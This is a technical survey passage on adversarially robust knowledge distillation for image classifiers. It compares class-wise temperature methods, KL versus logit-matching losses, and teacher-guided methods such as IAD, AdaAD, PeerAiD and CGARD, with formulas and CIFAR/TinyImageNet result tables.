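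Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Research reviewed in *GF-Score* (2026) found that an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes, and an attacker can target the weak ones. In a later test, a ResNet-18 student trained with RSLAD had an average robust accuracy of 51.25% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but only 25.50% on its worst class.

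Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, traced part of this gap to the labels. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially with a smoothing of 0.2 for every class, then reduced the smoothing to 0.05 for hard classes, on which the network is least robust, and raised it to 0.35 for easy ones. With ten classes, this gives the true class a target probability of 0.95 in a hard class and 0.65 in an easy one. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two worst classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average changed little, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

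Their method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), applies the same idea to RSLAD. It keeps the RSLAD loss but divides the teacher's logits by a separate temperature for each true class. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, describe an extended version. After each pass through the training data, the algorithm updates the temperature τ_k of class k by

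$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

Here R_k is the student's cross-entropy with the true label on class k, R̄ is the average over the classes, and η is a step size of 0.1. Suppose three classes have losses of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7. The average is 1.1, so the classes' temperatures change by −0.10, +0.02 and +0.08, which sharpens the labels for the hardest class and softens them for the other two. Every temperature starts at 1 and, in the CIFAR-10 experiments, stays between 0.5 and 5. ABSLD uses one set of temperatures for clean images and another for perturbed ones, while the student's own temperature remains at 1.

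The earlier cat example shows how much the label can change within the limits. The teacher's label for cat, dog, deer and truck was (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02). At a temperature of 0.5 it becomes about (0.79, 0.20, 0.01, 0.00), and at 5 about (0.33, 0.29, 0.22, 0.17). The classes stay in the same order, so the label still shows that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. For a student that gives the cat a probability of 0.50, the sharper label almost triples the upward pull on the cat logit, from 0.10 to 0.29, while the softer label pushes the logit down.

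The next table compares ABSLD with RSLAD under AutoAttack. "Worst" means the worst class on CIFAR-10 and the worst tenth of the classes on the other datasets.

| Dataset and student | RSLAD, average | RSLAD, worst | ABSLD, average | ABSLD, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.25% | 25.50% | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 50.67% | 23.90% | 48.71% | 30.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 26.46% | 3.70% | 25.39% | 5.60% |
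| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 26.32% | 3.30% | 24.57% | 6.70% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 18.78% | 0.90% | 17.70% | 2.30% |

ABSLD lowers average robustness by between one and two points in every row, but raises the robustness of the worst class on CIFAR-10 by about six points. The gains on the larger datasets are smaller in absolute terms, and the weakest classes there still have almost no robustness.

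Other methods protect weak classes by giving their images more weight in the loss or by training on larger perturbations of them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the best of these reached 29.50% on the worst class, with an average of 45.97%. ABSLD's average is over four points higher. Its lead of 1.5 points on the worst class is within the margin of error, because each CIFAR-10 class has only 1,000 test images. Adding both class weights and class-specific perturbation limits to ABSLD raised its worst-class accuracy to 35.00% but lowered its average to 49.17%.

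Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with smoothed labels and no teacher. Uniform smoothing gave 47.16% on average and 18.00% on the worst class, and adjusting the softness by class changed these to 46.09% and 25.70%. So class-wise adjustment has much the same effect with or without a teacher. RSLAD's unadjusted labels beat uniform smoothing by 4.1 points on average and 7.5 on the worst class, which supports the earlier finding about robust content.

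The size of the adjustment matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones throughout training, the average fell to 45.34% and the worst class to 24.40%, both below plain RSLAD. Another risk is that sharpening increases the teacher's confidence even when the teacher is wrong. The theorem behind the method assumes that the teacher is right, but Zhao and colleagues reply that the teacher is more accurate than the student even on the worst classes.

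In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite for individual images, with softer labels for harder images. They tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images through adversarial training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and fall on the test set, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images, and that softer labels reduce the resulting loss of robustness on the test set.

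The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A class can be hard because it resembles another class, and stronger supervision may then help the student separate them. An image can be hard because it is atypical or mislabeled, and training the student to fit that label teaches it nothing useful about other images. But hard classes presumably contain more hard images than other classes do, and for those images one method sharpens the label while the other softens it.

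## Logits or probabilities: squared error, KL and other distances

ARD and RSLAD both use KL, but ARD's published temperature on CIFAR-10 is 30 and RSLAD's is 1. This difference matters because the temperature determines how much of the teacher's output the loss compares. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* that KL becomes a squared error on logits at a very high temperature, and compares only the two networks' top classes at a very low one.

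### The two limits of KL

Let z^T and z^S be the teacher's and the student's logits for one image, with K classes. With the usual factor τ², the gradient of the KL loss on the student's logit for class k is τ times the difference between the two softened probabilities. When τ is large, every z/τ is small and e^{z/τ} is close to 1 + z/τ. The softened probability for class k is then

$$p_k^{\tau}\approx\frac{1+z_k/\tau}{K+\sum_j z_j/\tau}\approx\frac1K+\frac{z_k-\bar z}{K\tau}$$

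where z̄ is the average of the logits. Subtracting the teacher's probability from the student's removes the 1/K, and multiplying by τ removes the remaining τ:

$$\tau\big(S_k^{\tau}-T_k^{\tau}\big)\;\to\;\frac1K\Big[(z_k^S-\bar z^S)-(z_k^T-\bar z^T)\Big]$$

This is the gradient of a squared error between centred logits, meaning logits with their average subtracted:

$$\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}\|S^{\tau}\big)\;\to\;\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k\Big[(z_k^S-\bar z^S)-(z_k^T-\bar z^T)\Big]^2$$

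Hinton and colleagues had already derived a squared error, but they assumed that both networks' logits average zero. Kim and colleagues dropped that assumption.

In the cat example, the limiting gradient for cat, dog, deer and truck is (−0.13, −0.09, +0.07, +0.14). At ARD's temperature of 30 it was (−0.13, −0.08, +0.08, +0.14), so with logits of this size ARD is practically equivalent to matching logits.

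At a very low temperature, softmax puts almost all the probability on the largest logit. The student's probability for class k minus the teacher's then approaches 1 if only the student ranks k first, −1 if only the teacher does, and 0 otherwise. In the cat example, both networks rank cat first, so at τ = 0.1 the teacher's probability for cat is 0.999 and the student's is 0.994, which leaves almost nothing to learn. The usual factor τ² also shrinks the whole loss towards zero, and Kim and colleagues recommend using τ instead below a temperature of 1.

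### What softmax discards

Softmax discards only the average logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so KL does not depend on the average at any temperature, whereas plain squared error does. Kim and colleagues found that a student's average logit drifted away from zero under KL, and further at higher temperatures, while the teacher's stayed close to zero. They argue that this keeps the student from matching the teacher fully. But the average affects neither the predicted class nor the gap between logits that an attacker has to close, so it is hard to see how it could affect robustness by itself.

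At a temperature of 1, KL also puts little weight on information that softmax keeps about unlikely classes. Suppose the teacher gives the truck a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.0001. If the other classes roughly agree, the student's truck logit is about 2.3 too low, yet the gradient on it is only −0.0009. Squared error on the logits would give it the same gradient as a cat logit with the same error. The difference could matter, because Seguin and colleagues' logit-editing experiments found useful information in up to seven of a robust teacher's ten logits.

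More logit matching usually improves clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-28-4 into a WideResNet-16-2 on CIFAR-100, using only the teacher's outputs. They then repeated the test with a teacher trained for just ten epochs, which classified 53.77% of its training images correctly. The table gives the students' clean accuracy.

| Loss | Fully trained teacher | Poorly trained teacher |
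|---|---|---|
| KL, τ = 1 | 72.90% | 51.36% |
| KL, τ = 5 | 74.88% | 50.11% |
| KL, τ = 20 | 75.15% | 49.69% |
| KL, limit of high τ | 75.51% | 49.46% |
| Squared error on logits | 75.54% | 49.20% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from raising the temperature. Squared error adds only 0.03 points to the high-temperature limit of KL, which fits the view that the average logit matters little. The order reverses with the poor teacher, presumably because a student that matches the teacher more closely also copies more of its mistakes. Squared error also did badly on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 student reached 75.84%, below the 76.28% it reached without a teacher and the 77.52% it reached with KL at τ = 20.

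A robust teacher also makes many mistakes on its training images, but copying those seems to help a student's robustness.

### Absolute error on a robust teacher's logits

Seguin and colleagues compared logit and probability matching when they distilled robust ResNet-18s on clean images. One set of students matched the teacher's logits using L1 error (the sum of absolute differences), and the other matched its softmax probabilities using KL. Matching logits consistently transferred more robustness. With a teacher from epoch 100 of adversarial training, the logit-matching student was 25 percentage points more accurate under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

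Seguin and colleagues suggest that absolute error works much like a higher temperature, without the need to tune one. Students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than students trained to minimise KL. They think this is probably because the logit loss made the teacher easier to copy, but they did not test that explanation separately.

The 25-point difference probably comes from the large logit gaps that a late teacher has on its training images. When the true class's logit is ten higher than another class's, the other class has a probability below 0.00005, and the target for KL at a temperature of 1 is practically a hard label. Absolute error avoids this problem because its gradient has the same size for every logit that differs from the teacher's, however unlikely the class. Even with absolute error, though, the student gained no robustness from the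 epoch-200 teacher.

The comparison replaces both probabilities with logits and KL with absolute error, so it doesn't separate their effects. Goldblum and colleagues raised only the temperature, and their clean-image student gained only about three points. By the limit above, that change is mostly a move from probabilities towards logits. But the student's teacher had already transferred robustness well at τ = 1.

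### Matching a standard network's logits on perturbed images

Adversarial logit pairing used squared error on logits too, but paired a network with itself. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, paired it with a second network that sees only clean images. In their notation-free summary, the student's logits on x' should resemble an ordinary network's logits on x, so that the student inherits the ordinary network's more accurate class boundaries. The full method, LBGAT, trains both networks together from scratch:

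$$\min_{S,\,T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big\|z^S(x')-z^T(x)\big\|_2^2+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,T(x)\big)\Big]$$

A PGD attack using the true label generates x', and β is 1. The cross-entropy term keeps T accurate on clean images, while the student has no classification loss of its own. The squared error moves the student's logits towards T's, but it also moves T's logits towards values the student can reach under attack.

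T is an unusual teacher because it is neither robust nor large. In most of the experiments, it was a ResNet-18 and the student was a WideResNet-34-10. But T has to be a separate network. When Cui and colleagues let T and the student share their convolutional layers, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.05% to 24.02%.

Other experiments replaced squared error with KL or added a cross-entropy term for the student. These are the CIFAR-10 results with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

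| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| LBGAT, squared error | 88.22% | 57.55% |
| LBGAT, KL | 88.00% | 56.10% |
| LBGAT, squared error, with cross-entropy for the student | 88.35% | 55.50% |

Squared error beats KL by about 1.5 points of robust accuracy. A plausible cause is that KL neglects unlikely classes at low temperatures. Cui and colleagues instead explain that squared error makes the networks share a class boundary, while KL makes them share a distribution. That cannot be the whole reason, because two networks with identical probabilities also have identical boundaries. Adding hard labels for the student lowers robust accuracy more than switching to KL does, which agrees with what Goldblum and colleagues reported for ARD.

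PGD-20 slightly overestimates LBGAT's robustness. The next table gives the AutoAttack results, including those for a version of LBGAT that adds the TRADES penalty.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT with the TRADES penalty | 81.98% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.50% | 26.87% |
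| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT with the TRADES penalty | 60.43% | 29.34% |

LBGAT mainly improves clean accuracy, which is 13.5 points higher than with TRADES on CIFAR-100 at the same robustness. On CIFAR-10, the two methods are equally robust within the margin of error.

It is surprising that an ordinary network helps here, because Zi and colleagues lost almost nine points when they gave RSLAD an ordinary teacher's labels. Joint training may be one reason, since it lets the guide adapt to the student. But Cui and colleagues also tested a fixed guide, an ensemble of two ordinary networks, and it still raised PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.87% with adversarial training to 55.40%. The target may also explain some of the contrast, since an ordinary network's probabilities, unlike its logits, are close to hard labels. Training RSLAD's student to match an ordinary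 teacher's logits with a squared error would settle whether it does, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Splitting KL into two losses

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, found a squared error inside KL at every temperature. Take a target network with logits u and probabilities t, and a second network with logits z and probabilities s. Their theorem states that KL(t‖s) gives the same gradients as

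$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}t_jt_k\Big[(u_j-u_k)-(z_j-z_k)\Big]^2+\mathrm{CE}(t,s)$$

provided that the first part updates only u, the second part updates only z, and training treats the weights t_j t_k as constants. The two expressions have different values but train the networks identically. The first part compares the gaps between every pair of logits, and the weights concentrate it on likely classes. For the robust teacher's label in the cat example, the cat-dog pair has a weight of 0.18 and the deer-truck pair has 0.0016.

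In TRADES, the same network produces u from the clean image and z from the perturbed one, so both parts have an effect. In distillation, the teacher is frozen, so the first part has no effect and only soft-label cross-entropy remains, which matches the earlier derivation.

KL with a frozen teacher is still lowest when the student matches the teacher, so this isn't quite the defect that Cui and colleagues consider it to be. Their improved loss, IKL, lets the squared error update z as well, which amounts to adding a second loss that acts directly on the logits. If all the weights were equal, at 1/K², this second loss would be exactly the high-temperature limit that Kim and colleagues derived.

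IKL also changes the weights. A network may assign most of the probability for a hard image to a wrong class, so IKL computes the weights from the average prediction for all images with the same true label, softened with a temperature of 4.

The table shows the effect of each change. The CIFAR-100 column comes from a strengthened version of TRADES without a teacher, and the ImageNet column comes from ordinary distillation of a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18.

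| Loss | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% | 71.03% |
| With the squared error updating both sides | 62.69% | 30.42% | 71.80% |
| With class-average weights too (IKL) | 65.76% | 31.91% | 71.91% |

On ImageNet, where the squared error had been inactive, switching it on gives most of the gain. In adversarial training it adds only 0.1 points of robustness over KL, and the class-average weights supply almost all of the improvement. Most of the benefit there thus comes from using the true label to decide which logit gaps matter, more than from the choice between squared error and KL. (The gain in clean accuracy is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives IKL 63.40% with the same AutoAttack figure.)

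The improvement is smaller in stronger training setups. Cui and colleagues replaced only the KL loss with IKL in an existing method that trains a WideResNet-28-10 on millions of generated images. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.18% on CIFAR-100 and from 67.31% to 67.75% on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with IKL reached 57.09% on CIFAR-10. All figures are averages over three runs. None of the networks had a robust teacher, so how much IKL would add to ARD or RSLAD is an open question.

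### Absolute, angular and Dice losses

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) compared three distances on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, using the same training setup for each. They fine-tuned an ordinary network on perturbed images, with a penalty if its internal features, taken before the logits, moved away from those of the original network.

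| Distance | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 88.34% | 50.06% |
| Absolute error | 88.31% | 50.13% |
| Angle between the two vectors | 88.52% | 50.20% |

The largest difference in robust accuracy is 0.14 points, or 14 test images, which is too small to rank the distances. Even the angle, which ignores the length of the vectors, does no worse. Adding the penalty mattered more than the choice of distance, raising accuracy under PGD from 51.3% to 52.3% and clean accuracy by about the same amount.

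Dice adversarial robustness distillation (DARD, 2025) builds its loss on the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap that is common in image segmentation. In its usual squared form, the Dice loss for a target t and a prediction s is

$$1-\frac{2\sum_i t_is_i}{\sum_i t_i^2+\sum_i s_i^2}=\frac{\sum_i(t_i-s_i)^2}{\sum_i t_i^2+\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The right-hand side is a squared error on probabilities, divided by a measure of how confident the two predictions are. In the cat example it is about 0.019, 63% of which comes from the cat's probability. A Dice loss of this form therefore gives unlikely classes very little influence, the opposite of what matching logits does.

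### Does the distance matter more on clean or perturbed images?

The choice of distance seems to matter much more when the student trains on clean images. In that setting, choosing between logits and probabilities made a difference of up to 25 points, whereas the largest difference on perturbed images was 1.5 points, between squared error and KL in LBGAT. Goldblum and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like test by varying the temperature for MobileNetV2 students in both settings. Robust accuracy varied by about three points when the students trained on clean images and by less than two in ARD, though the teachers differed.

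This pattern makes sense because a student that trains only on clean images can become robust only by copying fine detail in the teacher's outputs, including the logits of unlikely classes. A loss that neglects those classes discards much of what the student can learn from. When the student trains on x', even a crude target rewards stable predictions, so the fine detail adds much less. For example, an ARD student became fairly robust even with labels from an ordinary network.

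The 25-point gap comes from a single late teacher, and no study has yet compared the same distances and teachers with and without the attack. For adversarial distillation, existing results suggest that changing the distance adds about a point, less than the 1.8 points Zi and colleagues gained by changing ARD's search and labels together.

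## Asking the teacher about perturbed inputs: IAD, AdaAD and CGARD

ARD and RSLAD use the teacher's clean prediction T(x) as a fixed target for every point within ε of x. But a robust teacher's probabilities vary between those points. For example, the teacher may assign a slightly higher dog probability to a perturbed photograph of a cat than to the original. The teacher's prediction on the perturbed input, T(x'), captures this difference, but it may be wrong if the attack also works on the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues tried T(x') and rejected it when they designed ARD, but several later methods returned to it.

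### IAD: less weight on a teacher that the attack fools

*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* introduced introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) because a robust teacher becomes less accurate on the student's adversarial images as training proceeds. On CIFAR-10, the teacher classified a growing number of images correctly when they were clean but incorrectly when they were perturbed. *PeerAiD* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reported the same decline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a further drop when the learning rate decreased. The teacher's accuracy probably declines because it was trained only on attacks against itself.

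IAD responds by dividing the weight between the teacher and the student's own clean prediction:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big),\qquad \alpha=\big(T_y(x')\big)^{\beta}$$

T_y(x') is the probability the teacher gives the true class on the perturbed image, so α differs from image to image. Early in training, α stays at 1 because the student's own predictions are still poor. The second term is the TRADES penalty. A PGD attack on the true label finds x'. The order of the two arguments in KL varies between papers, and the formulas here put the target first, as Lee and Chung do.

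The exponent β controls how quickly the teacher loses influence. At β = 1, a teacher that gives the cat a probability of 0.60 on x' gets a weight of 0.60, and one that gives it 0.10 gets 0.10. The main experiments use β = 0.1, which raises these weights to 0.95 and 0.79, so the teacher keeps most of the influence even when the attack has fooled it.

IAD uses T(x') only to decide how much weight to give T(x) as a target. This is slightly odd, since T(x) does not get worse when the attack makes the teacher misclassify x'. The argument for it is that a teacher whose prediction changes so close to x is not robust on that image, while the student's prediction becomes more robust during training.

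A later version of the paper fixed the weight on the teacher's term at 1 and kept 1 − α only on the student's term. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18s as both teacher and student, students trained with this revised loss reached 48.66% accuracy under AutoAttack when the teacher was adversarially trained, compared with 48.05% for ARD. With a TRADES teacher, they reached 50.17%, compared with 49.92%. Clean accuracy was about one point lower in both cases.

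The evidence that the weight should depend on the image is thin. With the adversarially trained teacher, the tests compare several weightings under PGD-20.

| Weight on T(x) | Weight on S(x) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ARD) | 0 | 83.13% | 51.36% |
| α (original IAD) | 1 − α | 83.33% | 51.77% |
| 1 (later IAD) | 1 − α | 82.09% | 52.14% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81.46% | 52.77% |
| 1 | 4 | 77.34% | 55.78% |

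The original loss improves on ARD by less than half a point. In the other rows, putting more weight on the student's prediction raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy, as a larger β does in TRADES. A constant weight of 0.5 fits the same pattern. Raising IAD's exponent from 0.01 to 1 increased PGD-20 accuracy by about one point, but AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.26% and 48.73% with no trend.

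IAD's premise also fails for some teachers. Lee and Chung found that some highly robust networks stay confident in the true class even on the student's adversarial images. With such a teacher, α is close to 1 for most images, so IAD is nearly the same as ARD.

### AKD: correcting the perturbed prediction with the true label

Adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), which Maroto and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses T(x') as part of the target:

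$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\alpha\,T(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y,\;S(x')\big)$$

Here α is again a single number for all images, and the attack on the student uses the true label. Maroto and colleagues include the teacher's output on x' in the target so that the student copies the teacher's behaviour where attacks happen. They include the true label to compensate for the uneven quality of the teacher's predictions there.

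They tested AKD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with teachers and students of the same architecture, because they wanted to improve a network, not compress it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 taught by a robust ResNet-18 reached 47.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 46.99% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 24.61%, against 19.67% for adversarial training. The 19.67% baseline looks weak, since an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 24.99% in the later AdaAD experiments.

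A stronger test used a WideResNet-28 with generated training images and averaged weights. The adversarially trained model had 58.18% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. An AKD student with α = 1, which uses no true labels, reached 60.55%, and one with α = 0.8 reached 61.23%. On CIFAR-100, the same share of true labels added only 0.09 points.

Goldblum and colleagues had found that a hard-label term on x' made ARD students less robust. The two results are compatible if T(x') is wrong more often than T(x), so correcting it helps more.

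### AdaAD: searching for disagreement

In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that training against a fixed target, whether y or T(x), pushes the student to give identical probabilities everywhere within ε of x. They call this an overcorrection towards smoothness and blame it for part of the loss of clean accuracy. Robustness only requires the top class to stay the same in that region, so the probabilities can still vary from point to point, as a good teacher's do.

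Ideally the student would match the teacher at every point near every image. No training run can check them all, so adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD) looks for the point where the two networks disagree most and reduces the disagreement there:

$$x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x')\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big)\Big]$$

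Huang and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the clean term. If the largest disagreement between student and teacher around an image were zero, the student would withstand every attack on that image that the teacher withstands.

Because x' appears in both predictions, the search follows gradients through both networks. The gradient on the student's logits is s − t, as before. For a teacher logit u_k it is

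$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_k}\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)=t_k\Big(\log\frac{t_k}{s_k}-\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)\Big)$$

Suppose that at some step the teacher gives the perturbed cat image the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02) for cat, dog, deer and truck, and the student gives (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). The gradient is (+0.08, −0.01, −0.05, −0.02) on the teacher's logits and (−0.10, 0.00, +0.07, +0.03) on the student's. The search moves uphill, so it favours changes that raise the teacher's cat probability and lower the student's. Nothing in an ordinary attack preserves the teacher's answer. This is a weakness when the teacher misclassifies the image as a dog, because the search then raises the teacher's dog probability and training passes the mistake on to the student.

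### AdaAD's results and cost

Huang and colleagues retrained RSLAD with the same teachers for comparison. All these networks trained with a search limit of 8/255.

| Dataset and student | Teacher | RSLAD, clean | RSLAD, AutoAttack | AdaAD, clean | AdaAD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-20 | 83.52% | 48.66% | 85.58% | 51.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.60% | 48.45% | 86.75% | 50.06% |
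| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-34-20 | 81.11% | 46.75% | 83.79% | 47.66% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.24% | 47.18% | 86.80% | 47.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | 59.55% | 27.77% | 62.19% | 26.74% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.04% | 24.56% | 61.44% | 25.91% |

AdaAD's clean accuracy is two to five points higher than RSLAD's in every row, as expected from the smoothness argument. Its robust accuracy is higher in all rows but one. The robust gains probably overstate AdaAD's advantage, because Huang and colleagues also set RSLAD's α to 1, which removes the clean term that Zi and colleagues had recommended keeping.

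Their best result is 54.23% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without extra training data. It required the WideResNet-34-20 teacher, which scores 57.71%, and a search limit of 32/255 during training, four times the 8/255 still used in the test. With the smaller teacher, the same increase in the search limit raised the student from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above the teacher's 51.79%.

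Other methods cannot use such a wide search. At 32/255, the clean accuracy of students trained with ARD, RSLAD, IAD and AKD fell below 60% and their AutoAttack accuracy below 40%, while AdaAD's clean accuracy hardly changed. An attack that large can alter an image so much that a small network can no longer classify it, but a fixed target still trains the student to give the original answer, whereas AdaAD's target changes with the image. AKD's target also contains T(x'), but AKD finds x' by attacking the true label, so its drop in accuracy suggests that the search makes the difference.

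AdaIAD combines AdaAD with IAD's weights. It raised the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 52.96% and 50.74%, but with the MobileNetV2 student and the smaller teacher, it lowered the result from 47.97% to 46.03%.

A ten-step search takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the teacher for each batch, whereas RSLAD takes one forward pass. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, the teacher accounts for nearly all the training computation. Lee and Chung reduced this computation with their linear approximation.

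### Teachers that adapt to the student

If the teacher fails on the student's adversarial images because it has never trained on them, one solution is to train it on them. In PeerAiD, a second network P, the peer, starts from scratch alongside the student. The search maximises KL(P(x)‖S(x')). Both networks then train on the resulting x', the peer with the true label and a term that pulls it towards the student's prediction. The student's loss is

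$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x')\big)+\lambda_2\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\tau}(x')\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big)+\lambda_3\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big)$$

The peer becomes far more accurate on the student's adversarial images than a pretrained robust teacher, but its accuracy is close to zero against attacks on itself. A network can therefore predict well on x' without being generally robust. The peer also avoids the clean accuracy loss of a robust teacher.

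Jung and colleagues tested PeerAiD with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 students. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 had 52.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 27.33% on CIFAR-100 and 21.67% on TinyImageNet, compared with 51.03%, 25.96% and 20.01% for the best competing method on each dataset. The comparison isn't quite even, because only PeerAiD and one competitor used averaged weights, and the competitors' teachers were no larger than their students.

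It is also unclear how much P(x') contributed on CIFAR-10. The supplement to *PeerAiD* (2024) gives the weights for that dataset as λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0 and λ₃ = 1. In the formula above, these weights remove the only term that trains the student to match the peer, so the peer is used only in the search. The first two weights may be listed in the wrong order.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, adjust the teacher after distillation instead of during it. They first train a student with AdaAD, freeze it, and fine-tune the teacher for 20 epochs with a two-part loss. One part trains the teacher to match the student's clean prediction S(x) on the perturbed image where the teacher's prediction differs most from S(x). The other part corrects the teacher on clean images, using the student's prediction on a version of x altered to make the student more accurate. They then train the student for another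 30 epochs with the fine-tuned teacher.

One such cycle raised AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.07 to 0.85 points across six combinations of dataset, teacher and student, but PGD-20 accuracy fell in three of them. PeerAiD did worse in these tests than in its own paper, and trailed AdaAD by about two points with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### CGARD: one point for the student and another for the teacher

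AdaAD has to find a single image that serves both networks. Collaboratively guided adversarial robust distillation (CGARD), from the same group as CARD, uses two. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, x' is the point that challenges the student, and a second point x'' near the same image is one on which the teacher does well. One search finds both:

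$$\max_{x',\,x''}\;\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,T(x'')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x'')\,\|\,S(x')\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(y,T(x'')\big)\le\mathrm{CE}\big(y,T(x)\big)$$

Both points stay within ε of x. Under the constraint, the teacher must give the true class at least as much probability on x'' as on the clean image. Each search starts at x with a little noise and takes ten steps of 2/255. After every step, the algorithm checks the constraint and resets x'' to the clean image if x'' violates it.

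The idea of a nearby low-loss image comes from squeeze training, an adversarial training method for a single network. To justify using one here, Li and colleagues bound how far an attacker must move an image to change the teacher's answer. If the teacher gives the true class a probability p, and no logit changes by more than L times the size of the perturbation, their bound simplifies to

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ge\frac{1}{2L}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

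A higher p therefore puts x'' further from the teacher's decision boundary. This shows that the teacher's output on x'' is stable, but not that it is a better target for a student that is given x'.

The student's loss combines the teacher's predictions on the two points:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x'')\,\|\,S(x')\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

with α = 0.7. Both terms act on S(x'), so together they have the same gradient as one KL term with the mixed target (1−α)T(x'') + αT(x'). This is AKD's target with T(x'') in place of the true label.

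In the cat example, suppose the attack has changed the teacher's prediction to (0.40, 0.45, 0.12, 0.03), which puts dog slightly ahead of cat, while its prediction on x'' is (0.70, 0.22, 0.06, 0.02). The mixture is about (0.49, 0.38, 0.10, 0.03). Cat is again the most probable class, and the target still shows that the image resembles a dog. This correction can fail if the teacher is badly wrong on the clean image, because the teacher can then misclassify x'' even though x'' satisfies the constraint.

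Li and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student. The teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Search | Target | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | T(x'') only | 82.64% | 51.84% |
| Joint | T(x') only | 83.13% | 51.83% |
| Joint | Both | 82.96% | 52.46% |
| Sequential | Both | 84.25% | 51.01% |

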